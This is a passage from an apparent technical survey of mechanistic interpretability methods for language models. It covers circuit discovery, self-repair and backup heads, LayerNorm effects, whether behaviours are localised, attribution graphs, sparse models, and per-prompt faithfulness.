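| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0.00 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Additive | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0.00 |

These numbers fit the three gates almost perfectly, but much of the fit follows from how the edges were selected. An edge is labelled OR because removing it alone has little effect and restoring it alone has a large one. The experiment confirms that the labels are consistent, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-2 is built from these three types of gate.

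After IOI circuits of 1,000 edges found with ACDC were removed, the rest of the model still had an accuracy of 40% if the search had used only noising and 33% if it had used both noising and denoising. The figures were 39% and 26% for edge attribution patching, and 32% and 26% for a third method, which learns which edges to keep. The combined search therefore left fewer alternative routes outside the circuit. Denoising alone did nearly as well on this measure (34%, 29% and 27%), but its circuits were worse at performing the task on their own.

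The OR edges mostly came from heads with the same role. For example, several induction heads fed one S-inhibition head. AND edges more often joined heads with different roles. This fits the idea that OR gates connect interchangeable components, although the roles come from the original IOI paper.

In some arrangements, patching one component at a time misses part of the mechanism whether we corrupt or restore it. Suppose a component works if it receives a signal from C and from at least one of A and B. Corrupting A has no effect because B still works, and restoring A in a corrupted run has no effect because C is still corrupted. Corrupting components one at a time finds only C, and restoring them one at a time finds nothing. To find A, we have to corrupt it together with B or restore it together with C. Chen and colleagues mention that their searches can miss OR gates beneath AND gates, and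 that their scheme doesn't cover other gates, such as exclusive-or.

The sorting also works only if the two searches return circuits of similar size. If noising returns many more edges than denoising, some additive edges will appear only in the noising circuit and be misclassified as AND edges.

### How to measure self-repair

Gates describe how the output depends on which components are active, but not whether a second component was active all along or changed its behaviour after the first was ablated. Researchers compare direct and total effects to detect such changes.

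A component's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the right token, with every other component held fixed. Its total effect is the change in that logit when we ablate it and let everything downstream recompute. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

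where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit after ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ the change in the ablated component's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit. If ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3, since $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

This number is a net figure. If one later component adds 0.6 and another stops working and takes away 0.3, the result is the same 0.3. The number also includes only components' direct effects on the output. An S-inhibition head works by changing where the name movers attend, so most of its contribution is indirect, and the formula would miss a backup that does the same job.

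### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its activations with those from 15 other prompts, and measured the effect on the logit of the model's top answer.

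For most prompts and layers, McGrath and colleagues found that a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads.

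They also found that many late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the top answer, and lower it less when an earlier attention layer stops raising it. They call this normal lowering erasure. A toy model shows how erasure differs from a backup. In it, an earlier component sends $x = u$ to the output and a later one adds $f$, so the output is $y = x + f$.

- With erasure, $f = -x$. The output is 0 in the intact model and still 0 after ablation.
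- With a backup, $f = 0$ as long as $x = u$, and $f = u$ otherwise. The output is $u$ in both cases.

Ablating the earlier component has no total effect in either case, but only the backup preserves the signal.

In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer's direct effect was most closely related to the response at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in the downstream change. Attention layers provided much of the response when earlier layers were ablated, but MLP layers provided almost all of it when layer 23 was ablated. So the strongest statistical evidence for "self-repair" in this model comes mainly from reduced erasure by MLP layers, rather than from backups taking over.

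Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2's backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues say their results disprove this, because their model was trained without dropout. But the results show only that self-repair doesn't require dropout, which may still have encouraged backups in GPT-2.

### Imperfect repair, normalisation and opposing neurons

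Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, using a million tokens for most models. In several model families, many heads in the later layers had smaller total effects than direct effects.

The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For a single head in Pythia-410M, the repair could be close to zero on one token and exceed the head's direct effect on another, so that ablating the head improved the prediction there. An average over tokens can therefore hide cases where a component matters a great deal.

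Part of the repair came from a step that most circuit diagrams omit. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scaling factor that is proportional to its length, an operation called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains grows. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation, and no other component responds,

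$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$. The 2% change in scale has offset more than half of the loss without any other component taking over the head's function.

Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M and measured LayerNorm's scaling factor on the tokens where the head mattered most. The factor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they resampled the output, on 99% when they used the mean, and on all of them when they used zero. Across models, LayerNorm compensated for about 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. They describe this figure as a rough indication because they capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100. Elsewhere, they give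 it as LayerNorm's share of the repair, which is a different quantity.

They also traced the MLP response to individual neurons. Suppose an early head raises a logit by 1 and a later neuron responds by lowering it by 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the neuron in the final MLP layer that compensated most offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Which neurons compensated depended on the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

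Rushing and Nanda think that imperfect repair does limited harm to circuit discovery. They argue that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so these should still be detectable even if repair hides half of their effect. This argument is reasonable for ordinary text, but it may not hold for narrow tasks, where repair can be almost complete, as with the IOI name movers.

### Is self-repair the release of a standing opposition?

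Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it has one. In their account, some later components always counteract an earlier one, in proportion to its signal. Ablating the earlier component also removes this opposition, and the removal looks like repair.

To test this, the researchers weakened the earlier signal in steps. They asked four Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, whether statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed in one fact. In each model, they identified a "core" of one or two neurons. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the correct answer.

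Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on the current statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner. With midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and contrast $\Delta = a' - a$, they set the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value, at 0 the midpoint, and at −1 the partner's value. Replacing the neuron's value with any $v$ corresponds to a dose of $\lambda = 2(m - v)/\Delta$, so every ordinary ablation has a dose.

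Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on a true statement and 8 on its false partner. Setting it to zero is a dose of −9 on the true statement, far beyond its value for the opposite verdict. On the false statement, it is a dose of +9, which exaggerates the neuron's normal signal instead of removing it. Mean ablation is neutral on average if the two classes are balanced, but when a pair has a small contrast, even a small distance between the mean and the pair's midpoint becomes a large dose. In the paper's data, the dose from mean ablation reached 5.1 in size.

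At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later neuron or other direction $r$ contributed to the right verdict. They did this by replacing its value with the one from the partner statement and recording the loss. They claim that between doses of −1 and 1 this contribution follows a straight line (an affine law):

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

They call a direction a counterweight if its slope $\gamma_r$ is negative and a relay if it is positive. One neuron in Mistral has $\text{own}_r = -0.39$ and $\gamma_r = -0.40$. It lowers the score for the right verdict by 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 when the core is neutral. At a dose of −1, its contribution is about zero. Neutralizing the core therefore produces an apparent repair of 0.40, although the neuron still lowers the score for the right verdict.

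Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions that receive input from the core and that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". The slope differed reliably from zero in 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at the two half doses fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model.

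The count of 68 is weaker evidence for a straight line than it sounds, because it comes from a test of the slope alone. In the simplest version of the fit, the line explains less than 10% of the variance for some of those directions. At the half doses, interpolating between neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the fitted line's squared error, and a curve gave even less. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment shows that the response is smooth but doesn't establish its form. They also report that allowing for curvature barely changes the slopes, but this is expected when the doses are symmetric around zero.

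They repeated the experiment on IOI, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and 300 prompt pairs. Of the ten circuit heads in later layers, seven had reliable slopes and no dominant curvature, and all seven slopes were negative. The steepest was −0.89, for negative name mover 10.7, which McDougall and colleagues had already identified as a head that suppresses tokens the model is about to predict. The next steepest was −0.13.

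The number of later heads with reliable slopes depends on the analysis. Two of them no longer have reliable slopes if the fit leaves out the undamaged run, but all ten do under another way of setting the reference. The other negative name mover, 11.10, had a curved response, which became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues also fixed head 10.7. This supports their explanation that 10.7 carries much of the core's signal to 11.10, though they chose to fix 10.7 after seeing the curved response.

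A more serious problem is that a negative slope doesn't imply opposition to the right answer. One direction in Mistral contributes 0.22 to the right verdict in the intact model and 0.30 when the core is neutral. It counts as a counterweight, yet it supports the verdict throughout, and more strongly as the core weakens, much as a backup would. Head 10.0 is one of the seven IOI counterweights, but Wang and colleagues classed it as a name mover because it raises the right name in ordinary runs. "Released opposition" describes head 10.7 well, but the slopes for 10.0 and the backup name movers show a gradual response that could equally be gradual compensation.

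The single explanation also leaves out LayerNorm. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the three directions they checked. But they swapped signals instead of deleting them, which doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream. They accept that the LayerNorm effect is real for deletions, and they say their results don't rule out components that are inactive in normal runs and switch on after damage.

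Their strongest contribution is the method of intervening at several strengths, which can distinguish a gradual response from a switch, at least within the range the model normally uses. A single ablation can't do this because it gives only one data point.

### Redundancy, backups and counterweights

Suppose component B makes ablating component A less harmful than A's direct contribution would suggest. B may be redundant, sending the same signal as A in every run. It may also be a backup that starts only when A fails, or a counterweight that normally opposes A. The table gives a made-up example of each. A sends 2 in the first two rows and 4 in the last, and a redundant signal counts only once.

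| B's role | B's contribution, intact | B's contribution without A | Output, intact | Output without A | Output without B | Output without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Counterweight | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Ablations alone can't distinguish redundancy from a backup here, because all four outputs are the same in both cases. We have to record B's activity in the intact model and after ablating A. B sends the same signal both times if it is redundant, but only after the ablation if it is a backup.

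Ablating B alone in the intact model distinguishes a counterweight from either an idle backup or a redundant component. The output rises if B is a counterweight and stays the same if B is an idle backup. Weakening A by different amounts then shows whether B responds gradually or only once A's signal falls below some level.

A counterweight also can't preserve an answer that depends entirely on A. In the last row, ablating A lowers the output by 2 instead of 4, but none of the answer is left. In IOI, 95% of the logit difference remained after the name movers were removed, so something else must have supplied the right name. Weaker opposition from the negative name movers can explain only part of the result.

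The backup name movers probably don't all belong to one category. Two of them, 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and come before 10.0, so knocking out the name movers can't change their outputs. If these two heads help after the knockout, they were already helping before it, though LayerNorm may then amplify their effect. Other backup heads do respond. Rushing and Nanda gave backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to copy names. They also observed backup heads copying names in ordinary text, so these heads don't only repair damage.

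### Joint ablation and its cost

If two components cover for each other, ablating both should do more harm than the two single ablations added together. Let $L(A)$ be the loss from ablating A, and $L(A, B)$ the loss from ablating both. The interaction is

$$I = L(A, B) - L(A) - L(B).$$

In the toy gates, the interaction is $1 - 0 - 0 = 1$ for OR, $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$ for AND, and $2.5 - 1 - 1.5 = 0$ for the additive gate. Chen and colleagues measured about 0.26, −0.44 and 0.03 for the corresponding gates in GPT-2. A positive interaction suggests that A and B can replace each other, but it doesn't show whether B was active all along.

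The number of head combinations to test grows quickly with the number of heads in each. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 sets of three and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets in total. Testing every pair might not be enough, because backups mask the effect of removing all three IOI name movers together.

Completeness has the same problem on a smaller scale. It requires the circuit and the full model to respond alike to every knockout within the circuit. Suppose a gap between them appears only when we remove three particular heads of a 26-head circuit. A random set of five heads has a 0.4% chance of containing all three, and 30 such sets have only about an 11% chance of including one that does. A good average over random knockouts is therefore weak evidence of completeness. Wang and colleagues found their largest gaps with a greedy search.

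Random knockouts also give unstable scores. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC five times and scored each circuit on random knockouts of 2 to 5 components. The average gap was 1.1 (standard deviation 1.6) with 5 knockouts per circuit and 1.2 (standard deviation 0.6) with 30.

Some researchers prefer to test completeness by removing the whole circuit and measuring how much the model's output changes. This takes one intervention, and the result had a standard deviation of only 0.13 in one study. The test detects a backup outside the circuit, because the backup keeps the model working when the circuit is removed. But if the circuit includes only one input to an AND gate, the test can't detect the missing input, because removing the included one already breaks the gate. A circuit can therefore pass and still omit components that the behaviour needs, so "completeness" in this sense is closer to necessity.

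Looking for backups takes less compute if the experimenter ablates the components already identified and then tests the rest one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* does this, ranking heads by how much more they matter after the first ablation. With the three name movers removed, GPT-2 small has 141 other heads to test. The search finds components that compensate for the loss of the chosen set but misses those that compensate for each other, and the experimenter may have to repeat it after every discovery. Each larger ablation also takes the model further from its normal state, so it needs to be compared with ablations of random sets of the same size.

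### What a null result from one ablation shows

If ablating a component doesn't change the model's output on the tested prompts, the model can produce that output without the information the ablation removed. This supports leaving the component out of a circuit that only has to be sufficient for the behaviour. It doesn't show that the component is inactive in the intact model, or that the behaviour would persist if other components were ablated along with it.

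A useful next measurement is the component's direct effect. If the direct effect is large, something downstream offsets the loss, and the experimenter can check which later components changed and how much of the change disappears when the LayerNorm scale is frozen. If the direct effect is small, the component may still send information to later components, as the inputs of an OR gate do. Restoring the component in a corrupted run can reveal this, unless another necessary input is still missing. Effects on individual prompts also matter, because repair that is too weak on some tokens and too strong on others can average out to zero.

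Whether a backup component belongs in the circuit depends on what the circuit is claimed to explain. An account of how GPT-2 small normally completes the sentence about Mary and John can leave out backup heads that are idle on that prompt, but it has to include them if it also predicts what happens when the name movers fail.

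## Is the behaviour localised at all, or spread through the network?

A search for a small set of essential components can fail because no such set exists. The behaviour may depend on many parts, each with a small effect. Search algorithms usually return some subgraph even then, so finding a circuit doesn't show that the behaviour is localised.

### Compact, redundant and diffuse mechanisms

Consider three made-up models, each with 100 components and a score of 100% when intact. In the compact model, five components contribute 20% each and the rest contribute nothing. The redundant model has three copies of this five-component mechanism, and one copy is enough for the full score. In the diffuse model, every component contributes 1%. The table shows each model's score when we keep only the top-ranked components, and when we remove them. We assume the ranking lists the redundant model's copies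 one after another.

| Model | Keep top 5 | Keep top 50 | Remove top 5 | Remove top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Redundant | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Diffuse | 5% | 50% | 95% | 85% |

A plot of faithfulness against circuit size would rise steeply and then stay flat for both the compact and the redundant model, but would be a straight diagonal line for the diffuse model. Only removing the top-ranked parts distinguishes the compact model from the redundant one, so a researcher also needs to plot the effect of removing them.

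A single behaviour can be both localised and redundant. The IOI circuit contains 26 heads, a small share of GPT-2's total, but its name mover heads have backups.

### A hundred components that each contribute 1%

Suppose a model spreads the behaviour across many components and has a logit difference of 4. If ablating one component lowers the logit difference by 0.04, the drop is easy to miss when the logit difference varies much more than that from prompt to prompt.

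Now suppose a researcher estimates each component's effect with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points and keeps every component whose estimate exceeds 1.5%. All the true effects are 1%, so a component passes only if its estimate is too high by more than one standard error. If the errors are normally distributed, this happens about 16% of the time, and the search returns about 16 components. A second search on fresh prompts also returns about 16, but the two sets share only two or three.

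The selected components also look more important than they are. Their estimated effects add up to about 28%, but together they contribute only 16%, because components with overestimated effects are more likely to pass the threshold. To reach the IOI circuit's 87%, the researcher would have to keep 87 components, and any of the roughly $7 \times 10^{15}$ possible sets of 87 would do.

The choice of measure can hide that a behaviour is spread across many components. Suppose each component adds 0.1 to the right answer's logit, and the best wrong answer has a fixed logit of 6. The right answer loses with 59 components and wins with 61. As components are added, the logit difference rises evenly, but accuracy on that prompt jumps from 0% to 100%, as if the last few components had completed a mechanism.

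### Tracing a fact and editing it

If a few layers store a fact, one might expect those layers to be the best place to change it. Meng and colleagues used this reasoning to choose which layers to edit with ROME, their fact-editing method. They found the layers by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's name and then restores clean activations.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, recalled correctly. For each fact, they traced the MLP layers in groups of five. They then used ROME to replace the fact with a false one, editing each of nine layers in turn. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

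Tracing did not predict which edits worked. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages partly reflect a ceiling effect, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. The 94.7% of variance explained by the choice of layer probably comes mostly from the contrast between the last layer and the rest. But the ceiling can't account for the whole result. Across four editing methods and five editing tasks, including erasing and strengthening facts, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage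 points. The clearest positive relationship between tracing and editing success came from a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edited model had to correctly answer a prompt with added noise.

Hase and colleagues argue that tracing answers a different question from editing, not that tracing is wrong. Tracing measures where activations carry a fact during a run, whereas editing measures where a change to the weights best alters the answer. Suppose layer 10 adds 3 to the right answer's logit and no other layer contributes. An edit that makes layer 5 or layer 20 add 5 to a false answer's logit will change the output, even though layer 10 still stores and supplies the fact.

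This reply is convincing, but it also means that a successful edit can't confirm a localisation claim. Edits that work in almost any layer are compatible with a fact being stored in one layer or spread over twenty. Later work supports caution about both editing and tracing, since ROME's edits can act through pathways that are normally inactive, and tracing results depend on the noise and the number of layers restored together. Hase and colleagues also tested a second localisation method, setting activations to zero, and it predicted edit success no better.

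### Arithmetic by many small rules

Some behaviours fall between a single algorithm and diffuse computation. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B and three other models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, they found a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLP layers, with a faithfulness of 96%. The heads carry the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer there.

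They then searched within those MLPs and found that about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness, or 3,200 neurons across 16 layers for each operator. About 45% of the neurons important for an operator were unique to it.

Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtraction prompts whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond, for example, when the first number is even. No single rule determines the answer, but several contribute to the right one. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one type of rule, though the researchers had defined the types after looking at the neurons.

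Ablation gives better evidence for the rules. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the rule applied, and by less on average on prompts where it didn't. The same neurons were removed for both groups of prompts, so general damage to the network can't easily explain the difference.

The partial drop suggests a mechanism somewhere between the two extremes. If the mechanism were compact, removing an essential step would have ruined the answers, and if it were diffuse, no single type of neuron would have mattered so much. The mechanism is also more localised for a single prompt than for arithmetic as a whole. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to the prompt brought accuracy close to zero, while ablating the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less.

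Llama3-8B's errors are also consistent with a sum of many contributions. On prompts it got wrong, more neurons were applicable on average than on prompts it got right, but they added slightly less in total to the correct answer's logit.

### Localised in which units?

Whether a mechanism looks compact depends on how the researcher divides the network into parts. Suppose 100 components write in the same direction and each contributes 1% of the signal. If we define a new unit as the sum of their outputs, that one unit carries the entire behaviour, even though the network hasn't changed. Since anyone can construct such a unit after seeing the data, a claim of localisation is informative only if there is an independent reason for choosing those units.

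*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares circuits built from several kinds of unit on one task, subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the individual numbers that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream. The paper suggests that this is because the layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives neurons a special status that those numbers lack.

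The ranking method also affected the result. With integrated gradients, a common way of estimating each unit's effect, circuits of neurons were somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. With another gradient method, RelP, about 200 neurons (counting the same neuron at two token positions as two) were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated almost all of the behaviour. A poor ranking can make a compact mechanism look diffuse, because unimportant units enter the circuit before important ones.

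Even this set of 200 is small only when counted in neurons. When the researchers selected connections between neurons instead, they needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. A small count of one type of unit also reveals little about the components left out of the count. The neuron tests left the attention layers running, and the IOI circuit's 26 attention heads depend on MLP layers that the main test never ablated.

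### Attribution graphs and what they leave unexplained

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used learned features as the units of circuits. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that reproduces the outputs of a model's MLP layers using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. An attribution graph shows how the active features influence each other and the output on one prompt.

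The transcoder imitates the MLPs imperfectly. When it replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts, which included only prompts that the model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. To analyse a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder misses, as an error node, and fix the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right.

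Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence passes through features rather than errors. The completeness score, which differs from the completeness of a circuit, is the share of the direct inputs to important nodes that doesn't come from errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that we can trace all the way back to the words of the prompt.

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
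|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| Separate one for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If 80% of the input is explained at each step, a path of average length (2.3 steps) is about $0.8^{2.3} \approx 60\%$ explained. The same rough calculation for the separate transcoders, whose average path is 3.7 steps, gives $0.78^{3.7} \approx 40\%$, so the large gap between the two replacement scores comes mostly from path length.

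Shorter paths result partly from the choice of units. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a chain of seven features that all represent Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in layer 1. The resulting graph is easier to read, but if the original model reinforces the signal layer by layer, it doesn't show this.

Pruning a graph for one acronym prompt to different sizes shows how completeness varies with the number of nodes kept. The 27 most important nodes had a completeness score of 0.58, 55 nodes had 0.70, 137 had 0.83 and 236 had 0.87. The first 27 nodes added about fifty times as much per node as the last 99, which suggests a concentrated core and many minor contributors. These scores measure influence within the graph, so ablations in the original model could give a different curve.

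Error nodes seriously weaken any claim about the whole mechanism. They have no inputs in the graph, so nobody can trace whether their contribution is localised or diffuse. In one graph, for a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors. Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out how those patterns form. A graph for an IOI prompt could show information about "Mary" reaching the output, but not how the S-inhibition heads steer attention away from "John".

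Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from 2024. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They describe their published examples as existence proofs. The success rate is not an estimate of how many behaviours are localised, because the method can fail when the computation is diffuse, but also when it depends on attention or on features the transcoder didn't learn.

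A finding is more credible when it holds for different units, such as features and neurons. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" partly through features for Texas, and that replacing these with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* then found similar steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without using a transcoder. Its search returned 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Changing a group's activity altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. This is good evidence for an intermediate step, but it doesn't show that the 23 neurons are sufficient, because the researchers selected them by hand.

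Work on learned features has produced similar results for arithmetic. For "36+59", Ameisen and colleagues found that some Haiku features promote numbers in roughly the right range, while others activate when the last digits are 6 and 9 and promote answers ending in 5. These features feed into more precise ones in later layers, an arrangement the researchers call a "Graph of Heuristics".

### Models trained to have small circuits

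*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a paper from OpenAI, trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero, which made their computation easier to localise. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, the paper then searched for the smallest circuit that reached a chosen loss.

The circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In this circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the result to the end of the string. Removing the circuits while leaving the rest of the network intact severely harmed performance, so the rest of the network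 did not contain redundant copies of them.

The factor of 16 probably exaggerates how much more the dense model spreads its computation, because the paper measures circuit size mainly by the number of edges, and every nonzero weight between two retained nodes counts as one. If 20 neurons in a dense model each read from 20 channels, the circuit has 400 edges, even if most of them hardly matter. With 20 neurons in a sparse model that each read from two channels, it has only 40.

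The tasks evidently allow compact solutions, but this doesn't show that ordinary training finds them. The researchers paired a small dense model with a sparse one and trained linear maps, called bridges, to translate between their activations. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change in a second task had a weaker effect. These results, which the paper calls preliminary, show that the dense model uses related information, but not that it processes the information in an equally small circuit.

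Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability. The researchers struggled to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they don't expect the approach to produce or fully explain frontier models. Even in sparse models, some circuits are less tidy than the one for closing strings. For example, the simplified diagram of a circuit that counts nested brackets has 7 nodes and 4 edges but leaves out 48 neurons and 11 attention channels.

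*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found a similar contrast at the level of single weights. It reports that researchers can individually explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in dense models such as Pythia-70m.

### Evidence that would favour either account

The best evidence for localisation would be a small circuit, in units chosen beforehand, that preserves the behaviour on fresh prompts and whose removal destroys it. Removing other sets of the same size should do much less harm. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) comes close to this standard for subject-verb agreement. A circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head was 83% sufficient, compared with 88% for the whole part of the network under study, and the components outside the circuit had little effect. The circuit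 was also necessary and sufficient in further settings, though it did slightly worse on the simplest sentences. The paper uses distributed alignment search to narrow the head's contribution to a single direction, and this narrower claim needs the additional checks for learned directions.

If the behaviour is distributed, faithfulness should rise steadily with circuit size, and the damage from an ablation should depend on how many components we remove rather than which ones. In the diffuse model, removing any 20 components lowers performance by 20 percentage points. This pattern is much stronger evidence if it persists across several ranking methods and kinds of unit, including learned features, because one poor ranking or unsuitable unit can produce it alone.

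Several common results don't settle whether a behaviour is localised. If ablating one component has no effect, the behaviour may be spread through the network, a backup component may have taken over, or the ablated component may be irrelevant. A search for a circuit may fail because of the search algorithm, and an edit that successfully changes the model's output may override a fact stored elsewhere. If learned features give a compact account but a large part of the computation remains in error nodes, the localisation claim holds at most for the part the features explain.

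Studies of how much computation models use in general don't settle the question either. *Sparse or Dense?* (2026) found no evidence of pervasive sparse computation in language models, but *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026) reports pervasive sparsity in ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The two papers share much of their wording, so the later one may be a revision rather than an independent test. Even if the later paper is right, a model could use a different small part of the network for each prompt, in which case no single small circuit would explain the behaviour across all prompts.

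## On which inputs does the circuit fail?

The IOI circuit's score of 87% is an average, and circuits that behave very differently can have the same average. Telling them apart requires results for individual prompts. Suppose the full model's logit difference is the same on every prompt. One circuit could recover 87% of that difference each time. Another could recover all of it on 87% of prompts and none on the rest, and a third could recover 174% of it on half the prompts and none on the other half.

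### The spread across single prompts

Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's scores on individual prompts varied widely around the average. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. The docstring circuit's scores also varied widely across prompts. The researchers argue that a good circuit's score should vary little, because otherwise the search may have picked components that give very high scores on some prompts and very low scores on others, which balance out in the average.

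The IOI circuit's scores varied partly with the order of the names. They were consistently higher when the repeated name came first ("John and Mary went to the store, John gave") than when it came second ("Mary and John went to the store, John gave").

### Percentages with small denominators

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that most of the extreme scores come from the way researchers define the score. Let $Q_M$ be the change in the full model's output measure when the corrupted prompt is replaced with the clean one, and $Q_C$ the same change for the circuit. They define unfaithfulness as

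$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_C}{Q_M}\right|.$$

This score has the same weakness as dividing logit differences prompt by prompt, because $Q_M$ can be close to zero. The made-up prompts below show the effect for logit differences.

| Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −3 | 25% |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | +1 | 10,100% |
| −0.5 | 1 | +1.5 | −200% |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 100% |

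The circuit makes its largest error on the first prompt, but the second prompt has by far the most extreme score. On the third prompt, the circuit gives the right answer and the model doesn't, and the score is negative.

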